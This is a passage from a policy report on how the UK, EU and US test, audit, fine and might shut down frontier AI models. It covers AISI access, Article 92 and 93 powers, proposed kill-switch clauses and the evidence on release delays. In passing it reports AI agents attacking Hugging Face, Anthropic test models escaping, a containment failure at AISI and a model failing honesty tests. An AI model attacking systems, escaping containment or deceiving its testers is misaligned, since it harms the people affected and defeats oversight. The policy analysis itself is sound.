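Critics can reasonably worry that a tester that relies on developers' goodwill will avoid offending them. The government also wants other things from these companies, such as the up to £200 million in AI model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide for a British biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. AISI is separate from that programme, and its willingness to publish unflattering results is evidence that it doesn't protect developers. But outsiders would struggle to tell if it had softened a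 report or left one unpublished.

The case for the voluntary approach is that companies may share more with researchers who cannot punish them. A developer worried about a strange result can ask AISI for advice without handing evidence to a regulator. Developers also benefit because AISI sometimes finds weaknesses their own staff missed. This arrangement has worked well for much of the institute's short history, but it offers no remedy when a company or its government refuses to cooperate.

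### When the White House intervened

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for a restricted group of organisations. AISI did not get to test it before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

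The wider explanation emerged later in the month:

- On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.
- On 25 September, Bloomberg reported that a British official had confirmed the request.
- On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position.
- On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again.

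The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, made the request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with American partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government might want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But Britain also has software to repair, and AISI's testing is one way it finds out what to prepare for.

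Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer. If the reversal covered that model, the gap was about 40 days from its launch. Nobody has published the date of the White House request, so it is hard to tell exactly when the policy began.

It is also unclear how many models the request affected. Mythos 5.1 is the best-documented case. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to Washington, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to the 22 September launches of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld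 its models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that month that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

Google's case is also uncertain. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but Infosecurity Magazine lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models AISI was testing after the block ended. Google had announced the model on 30 September and restricted access to it.

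Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. When asked whether it would last, he told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. The Zero Energy results in December showed that AISI could test at least OpenAI's models.

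This episode is evidence against relying only on voluntary testing. De Zoete described relationships with developers as trusted, probably accurately, but trust between AISI and Anthropic was of little use once the US government objected. A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. If the US government also used export controls to forbid a company from sharing a model, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

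### The American testing centre

In February 2024, the Commerce Department's standards agency set up the US AI Safety Institute, the body that tests models for the US government. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in legally non-binding memoranda to give it access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and three more companies have since signed agreements.

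By late November 2026 the American centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The centre can work with classified information about weapons and is close to most of the companies it tests, but it has far less money than AISI for researchers and computing.

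Its agreements are formally as voluntary as AISI's, but American companies have more reason to cooperate with Washington than with London, because the US government buys their products and can restrict their exports. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the Trump administration had approved, although no safety statute required it to. The company said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", according to The Journal.

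Such pressure can get results quickly, but it is a poor replacement for legal powers. A statute would set out when officials may ask for a model, what they may do with it and how companies can challenge them. An informal request leaves all of this to whichever administration is in power, which may care more about protecting American systems than about the model's effects on anyone else. The UK and US bodies have a cooperation agreement and have tested models together before release, but the agreement didn't prevent the September block either.

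### The AI Office's power to demand access

The EU, unlike Britain, has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has obtained are not enough to tell. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

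Suppose a provider reports that its model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons, but outside scientists find that it does. The AI Office could first ask for the test records and discuss them with the provider. If still unsatisfied, the Office would consult the member states' AI Board and then send a formal request for access to the model. The request must state its purpose, its legal basis, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

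The Commission may ask for access through an API, which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers. Testers can learn a lot this way, but a company's filters might block the most important answers. Article 92 therefore also allows "further appropriate technical means", including source code. With deeper access, evaluators could compare the model with and without its safeguards to find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

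The AI Office's power is new, and it has much less technical experience than AISI. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that by March 2025 AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none. The AI Office had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser. Its staff had been busy organising the drafting of the Code of Practice with more than 1,000 participants.

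That comparison is now old, and the AI Office has ways to make up for its late start. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation. In 2025 it also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Still, a regulator needs enough expertise of its own to choose good contractors and notice when a company gives them the wrong version of a model.

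The AI Office is more independent of developers than AISI is because it doesn't depend on their goodwill. But it still faces political pressure as part of the Commission, which also wants AI companies to invest in Europe and has to deal with American anger about European technology rules. Demanding source code from a large American company would probably lead to a trade dispute.

Companies may also tell a regulator only what they must. This is a fair objection to making every safety conversation part of an investigation. It is a weaker objection to giving a regulator the power to demand access, because a company that knows the AI Office can use that power has a reason to cooperate before it does.

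Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two institutions could run joint tests after a model's release, share their testing tools and recognise each other's results. Some tests would stay separate because they involve confidential information. This would be a sensible division of labour, but companies might stop showing AISI their models if they suspected that it would pass private findings to the EU's regulator.

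Article 92 might not have solved Britain's problem with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so it could argue that the Act did not apply, as OpenAI could about its unreleased research model. Even if that argument failed, an American export ban could stop Anthropic from complying.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Under the Code of Practice, signatories must normally have both their own staff and qualified, independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. This is in addition to any testing by the AI Office. The company appoints the independent evaluators, so it has some influence over who examines its work.

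A company can skip outside evaluation if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it looked early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. A company that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

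The second exception could be a large one, because few organisations can test a model for biological or cyber risks, and those that can may be busy when several companies release models in the same month. But under a strict rule, a shortage of evaluators would delay releases or push companies towards less capable evaluators who were available. An AISI test could presumably count towards this requirement, in which case the British institute would be helping companies to comply with European law.

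Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do without its protections can learn more from that version than from a public chatbot, but must also be able to contain it. Containment of this kind failed at AISI in July.

### Private auditors in Illinois and California

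Auditing a developer is different from testing its model. A tester might ask whether the model can help someone hack a power station. An auditor might ask whether the developer ran the hacking test it promised, whether it did so before release, and who approved the model afterwards. The auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff to answer these questions, but may not need to use the model.

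In Illinois, the developer will presumably choose and pay the auditor for its yearly audit, as companies do for financial audits. The law also imposes duties on evaluators, which gives the state some power over them.

How useful the audits are will depend on what auditors are allowed to see. One model is the audit clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 53, which from 2030 would have given auditors everything the developer had produced to comply with the law, along with any other material they reasonably needed. If auditors have no such right, a developer could hand over its finished safety report but withhold emails in which engineers complained that they hadn't had time to test properly.

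Even an auditor with full access can only check a company against the standard that applies to it, and a vague framework leaves little to check. A company might also release several models between yearly audits, so an audit is better at finding bad habits than at stopping a particular release.

Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, address who may act as an auditor. Both began as bills in 2025. The 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI models against them. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries caused by a certified model.

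Supporters of this design argued that private experts could update their standards faster than a legislature could. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's designation if it did its job badly. As with Anthropic's draft bill, the objection is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier, and here the legal defence would make a lenient certificate more valuable. Withdrawing a designation would also come too late for anyone already harmed by a wrongly certified model.

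The 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, set rules on their independence and let the public report misconduct. It covered AI auditors in general, not only those who examine frontier developers. A public register makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor can judge a difficult biological experiment.

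Financial auditing suggests that letting companies pay their own auditors can work, but only if the auditors are supervised. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Frontier AI has no such board, and no long-established standards like those financial auditors use to decide what to look for. The same problems apply to the external auditors promised in the voluntary White House Accord.

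Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain combine public and private expertise. AISI would help define the skills needed to evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits laboratories and inspectors, would certify firms that have them. This would give private firms a common standard while leaving AISI free to do the hardest tests itself. The firms would still need access to the models, and certification alone would not oblige developers to grant it.

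## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules?

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require it to take a dangerous model off the market. California can seek a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and its frontier AI law gives officials no power to stop a model. Britain has no duties specific to frontier developers to enforce, and in September 2026 its government rejected a proposed power to shut down AI systems and data centres in an emergency.

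### Orders and fines in the EU

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National regulators can ask it to act but cannot fine a provider under those rules. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If doubts remain, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might limit the model to certain customers, while a withdrawal would end its supply in the EU. A recall would also cover copies that customers already have. All of these are requests under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that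 ignores one.

Suppose evaluators find that a model helps novices make a pathogen. The AI Office could open talks with the company, which might offer to limit detailed biology answers to vetted researchers. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the matter. If the company offered nothing useful, the Commission could require safeguards or tell it to withdraw the model.

These powers work best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access within minutes. They are much weaker against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

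Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it on a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

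The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe three-quarters of a year's turnover. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, which should protect the start-up from a fine near the maximum.

### What a $40 billion company could owe

For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum is

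0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set these amounts at $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it | Who brings the case |
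|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $3 million per repeat violation | 39 minutes | State attorney general |

California would need to prove 1,200 violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to reach the EU figure. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a company published no safety framework for a year, a court might find one violation, or one for each model the company released in that time. The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, was clearer because it set its penalty per violation per day. A year of the same breach could have cost a company up to $365 million.

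A California penalty could easily be smaller than the profit from breaking the law. Suppose the company's framework requires another month of testing before it releases a model that will add 1%, or $400 million, to its annual revenue. The delay would cost it about $33 million in revenue. A company that cared only about money would skip the testing and pay the $1 million penalty.

That calculation leaves out some consequences. If a court found that a company had broken its own safety promises, the company could lose government contracts and have a harder time raising money, and the finding would help anyone suing over an injury. Most developers would also rather not be known for breaking their promises. But these consequences depend on how other people react, and they are probably mildest for a company that already has a poor reputation for safety.

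Companies are also likely to pay less than the EU's maximum. In 2023 the Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then a record under the EU's privacy law. The fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover, and the law allows up to 4%. At the same rate, the company with $40 billion in turnover would owe about $400 million, still 400 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### What the states can and cannot do

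SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't, because the penalty section covers only large frontier developers.

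SB 53 gives officials no procedure for taking a model off the market, so a developer could pay a penalty for a misleading safety report while the model stayed on sale. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a developer. New York's final law no longer bans dangerous releases.

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the RAISE Act doesn't let members of the public sue either. Employees can sue under California's whistleblower rules. A person injured by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but must show that the developer's conduct or product caused the harm, and a missing safety report doesn't prove that by itself.

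Victims in the EU will soon have an easier route to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim's case even if the Commission never imposed a fine.

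California's attorney general relies on laws older and more general than SB 53 in his case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. One of them, the unfair competition law, allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but it also lets a judge order a company to stop a harmful practice. If the state wins, these laws could change how OpenAI tests its agents more than the maximum penalty under SB 53 would.

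### Enforcement so far

The Commission began by sending information requests to companies in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, as Arab 48 reported. The Commission should be able to tell from the answers which companies have a proper safety process and which need closer attention.

Fines would normally take much longer. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The Trump administration responded by barring Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. A large fine on an American AI developer could provoke a similar reaction, so the Commission may prefer binding promises where it can get them.

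In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. It claimed OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but it accepted that the wording was ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

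Ambiguous wording gives a company a reasonable defence, so SB 53 may be easiest to enforce against one that misses a deadline or publishes nothing. Illinois's compulsory audits could help from 2028, because an auditor may find breaches that the public documents don't reveal.

New York and Illinois had not enforced their laws by 4 December 2026 because the main duties had not yet taken effect. Britain has no binding rules specifically for advanced model developers.

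### Companies based abroad

A law can apply to a foreign company that the government has no practical way to punish. Article 54 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign and tell the Office if the provider is breaking the Act. This gives officials someone in the EU to contact, but the representative doesn't automatically owe the provider's fines.

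Courts in the member states can help the Commission collect a fine from a company's assets in Europe. American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so a company with no assets there might never pay. It would still risk losing its European customers, because few large businesses would want to build products on a model that the Commission had told its provider to withdraw.

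In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. This restricted the chatbot service, but anyone could still download the company's open-weight models.

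California's SB 53 also covers foreign developers, but it doesn't require them to appoint a representative. A Californian court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough, but publishing a model's weights on a website in China might not be, even if thousands of Californians downloaded them. This limit matters less for the leading American developers, because most of them have their headquarters or large offices in California.

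Britain can already put pressure on foreign websites. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a service that breaks the Act's rules on harmful content. In serious cases, it can ask the court to make internet providers block the service. Parliament could give a frontier AI regulator similar powers. They would work reasonably well against a paid chatbot but badly against a model that people run on their own computers.

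### Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a clause to the cyber security bill that would have allowed regulations giving the technology secretary "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs signed it, one an independent and the rest from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

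A minister could have used the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised a computer system within the bill's scope;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to it; and
- the result posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

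Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this one set no minimum number of deaths or dollar value of damage. It also covered AI under human control, so it could have applied if criminals used a model to attack the electricity grid. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses. If officials used the related powers to close premises or turn off systems, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

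The clause would also have required data centres that train or run AI to have equipment for carrying out a shutdown, a secure line to the minister and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could have reopened only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. An operator that ignored these requirements would have committed an offence.

According to UK Parliament's record of the Commons debate on 16 June 2026, Sobel argued that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain, and said that most are around London, Europe's largest data centre market. This is the best argument for the clause, because British officials can act against a data centre in Slough far more easily than against a company in San Francisco. Relying on location also limits the power, because many of the models people use in Britain run at least partly on computers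 abroad.

The clause had a gap for unreleased models. It covered AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, meaning those available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A new model that a company was testing privately in a British data centre might have met neither condition. A shutdown power would be most useful against this kind of experiment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, included an unreleased research model.

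ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked on the proposal with Sobel. It also suggests that the clause could have been the first law to define superintelligence. That reading is generous, because the word appears only in a list of subjects for a report that the government would have had to produce every six months, and no shutdown power depends on it.

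### Lord Clement-Jones and the government's refusal

The bill went to the Lords without Sobel's clause. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there. He argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown and needed one as a "vital safety net" to stop a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

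The Cabinet Office rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) reports that the government said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to AISI's work and the cyber security bill. Officials were still considering "further targeted interventions", provided they were proportionate.

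The government is right that a British shutdown order would not stop a model running in Virginia, but neither proposal depended on turning off AI everywhere. If an agent in a London data centre were attacking British hospitals, shutting down the computers it ran on could help even if other copies existed abroad. Making companies responsible for safety doesn't rule out an emergency power, which is for occasions when a company has failed or cannot act in time.

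The government could have made a better argument that it already has some of these powers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, which can prohibit activities or allow officials to seize property. Part 4 of the cyber security bill would let ministers give national security directions to organisations in the scheme, including data centres. A minister might be able to use either to have a system disconnected, but neither is designed for AI, and lawyers might dispute whether they apply while the attack continued.

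On that view, preparation was the most valuable part of Sobel's clause. A minister with a broad legal power could still lose hours if they had no secure line to the data centre and didn't know which racks of computers to disconnect. The government could require exercises and technical preparation without adopting the rest of the proposal.

*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a broad shutdown could do more damage than one misbehaving agent, because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services that depend on each other. The executive argues that Anthropic's test models escaped because systems were badly configured, and that an emergency power would not have prevented this. The executive recommends that organisations know what each agent can reach and be able to cut off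 that agent alone.

This is good advice for a company and a fair warning to ministers. A data centre may host hospital records and banking systems alongside the dangerous model, so closing the whole building should be a last resort. But Sobel's clause did allow a minister to shut down the AI system alone. Better configuration won't help once an attack is under way, so emergency powers are still needed.

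The executive also cites Article 55 of the AI Act as evidence that the EU prefers continuous monitoring to a "red button", but doesn't mention Article 93, which lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The EU relies on both monitoring and the power to remove a model, although the Article 93 procedure is probably too slow for an attack that lasts hours.

Another response was that a shutdown power would not reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology, the other problem in ITPro's headline. MPs had already rejected a clause that would have required a strategy on that dependence, by 255 votes to 77, according to UK Parliament. On defence, Smith notes that someone had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is behind 70% of websites. A government that cut off a powerful model during an attack might also cut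 off the people using it to repair their systems.

Supporters of a shutdown power kept pursuing it after September. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Sobel was also planning a separate AI security bill, and American legislators were proposing a similar measure.

### Telling British customers to stop

While rejecting a general shutdown power, the government proposed a narrower way to act against foreign suppliers. Government amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order an organisation providing essential services, or one of its important suppliers, to stop using a particular vendor's products, wherever in the world the vendor is based. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate because of a risk to national security.

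The amendments don't mention AI models specifically, but a model that a company supplies over the internet would very likely count as a service. If ministers decided that an American model was unsafe for running the electricity grid, they could order the grid's operator to disable it. They would normally have to consult the operator and the developer first, but could skip this for national security reasons. They could also require the operator to keep the order secret.

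Britain has used this approach before. In 2022 ministers ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers did not need Huawei's cooperation, because British law required the telecoms companies to comply. As introduced, the cyber security bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for operators that breached a ministerial direction.

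The developer would lose customers, but it would not pay a fine or have to change its model. The power could apply even if the developer had broken no rule, so it is a way to protect British services rather than a punishment. A power over customers cannot make a developer test a model or report an incident, and it would not stop people using the same model at home.

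## Do binding rules delay access to new models?

Rules have delayed some AI models in Europe, but most of those rules concern personal data, and Britain already has its own version of them. A study of releases up to May 2026 found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had held any model back, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone then under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The main practical objection to a British frontier AI law is that it could delay access to new models. A developer that finds the law burdensome could launch in America first, leaving British businesses waiting for tools that their competitors already have. People who use these models to find flaws in British software would have to wait too.

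### What GovAI counted

The most detailed evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They counted the models that reached the EU or UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each.

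By this measure, companies delayed or withheld about 41 releases (11%) in the EU and about 27 (7%) in the UK. These add up to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers assessed, so a model delayed or withheld in both markets apparently counts twice.

The researchers tentatively named regulation as the primary cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). Nine others had a different primary cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, accounted for most of the regulatory delays. Data protection law was especially a barrier where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text models.

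Few of the delays affected the best model available. The UK never waited for the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build on the model from the same day as American developers. Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026.

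The causes of the delays are less certain than the counts because public sources include the companies' own explanations, and a company lobbying against a rule has a reason to blame it. The report has also not been formally peer reviewed.

### Nearly the same law, different delays

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays to new models. In 2024 Meta released a multimodal version of Llama, which could handle images as well as text, in the UK but withheld it from the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta objected less to the GDPR itself than to how long EU regulators took to interpret it. GovAI similarly attributes the difference to EU regulators, who enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to training and running language models.

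This suggests that a company may delay a release because it doesn't know what a law requires, even if the requirement turns out to be manageable. A British frontier law would therefore be less likely to delay releases if the regulator published its guidance well before the duties began. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the EU is trying to fix part of its own problem through the separate Digital Omnibus proposal, which would make its data rules more workable for AI development. John Lidiard, one of GovAI's authors, told her that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

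Developers already face this kind of regulation in Britain, and would still face it if the country decided against a frontier law. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reported that ten large developers had changed their data practices or promised to do so after it examined them. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek (Burges Salmon, *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else*, 2026).

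### What the figures leave open

GovAI's data includes only ten months in which the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them during that time. The researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

Before enforcement began, a company that disliked a duty could release its model and ignore the duty, which was easier than delaying the release. Some did this with the public summary of training data that the Act requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) found no published summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still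 missing*). The lack of delays in early 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that companies find the Act easy to comply with.

Because GovAI's method uses America as the baseline, it would record no delay if a company postponed a launch everywhere to finish its European risk assessment. It also could not detect a delay caused by California's SB 53 unless the company released the model earlier in Europe.

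The study supports the modest claim that regulation in Europe has kept people from using some models, though usually not the best ones. British ministers can't use it to predict how developers would respond to a law about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties in such a law concern testing and security, whereas the GDPR raises the more basic question of whether developers may use much of their training data at all. A company can run another safety test in a few weeks, but removing millions of people's data from a finished model is difficult.

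### Cases since August 2026

By mid-October 2026, Apple, Meta and OpenAI had launched new AI assistants (Siri AI, Muse and dots, respectively) in the US, but these were largely unavailable in the EU. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reports that Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank concerned with monopolies, blamed the delay on the EU's strict technology laws.

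Apple's decision not to launch its new Siri in the EU supports the claim that binding rules delay access, but the dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open up to competitors. Apple would have to let rival assistants work with its devices. It argued that assistants need access to almost all of a user's messages, and asked for an exemption of at least 18 months while it built a safe way to provide this. The Commission refused. Its spokesman said the decision not to launch "is Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The Act does not apply in Britain, and ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that Apple's restrictions did not apply there.

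Muse reached Britain in late November. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that the ICO and the competition authority held talks with Meta before the launch. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme and made its terms fairer to customers. It's unclear whether the talks held up the launch. Muse also had faults, and once sent a Meta employee a message full of random bank balances. The cause of any delay is even less clear for dots.

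All three are consumer products built on top of models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of rules for the models themselves. The recent delays to frontier models had other causes, and Americans had to wait too. OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks to rebuild its safety tools after the Hugging Face attack, then opened it to all paying customers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI kept the model's most dangerous hacking abilities for a small group of trusted defenders. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also called off that model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

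The US government caused some of the most abrupt interruptions to access. Its export controls led Anthropic to halt access to Mythos and Fable in June. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the halt a "wake-up call" in its headline. In September, the White House also had new models withheld from British testers.

Another delay, the EU's wait for Anthropic's most powerful model, probably had mixed causes. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the wait at three months. The export controls lasted less than three weeks, so they cannot explain all of it. Anthropic was also choosing which organisations could use its most capable models, which may account for much of the rest.

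GovAI suggested in June that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The cases since then fit that view fairly well. None has a clear link to the AI Act's safety duties, although those duties have been enforced for only four months.

### What compliance costs

Published cost estimates for large developers are few and rough. In its best-known figures, from 2021, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Negotiators had not yet added the rules for general-purpose models, so those figures don't include the cost of testing a frontier model for biological risks.

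Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, produced a more relevant estimate in 2025. He asked several language models how much work New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would create for a large developer. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and about 300 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $220,000 and $560,000. Language models are a doubtful source for such numbers, and legislators later rewrote the bill, so the estimate is useful mainly as a sign of scale.

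The EU's process takes far more work. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual turnover employed 100 people full-time on it, at $500,000 each including overheads. The cost would be

100 × $500,000 = $50 million

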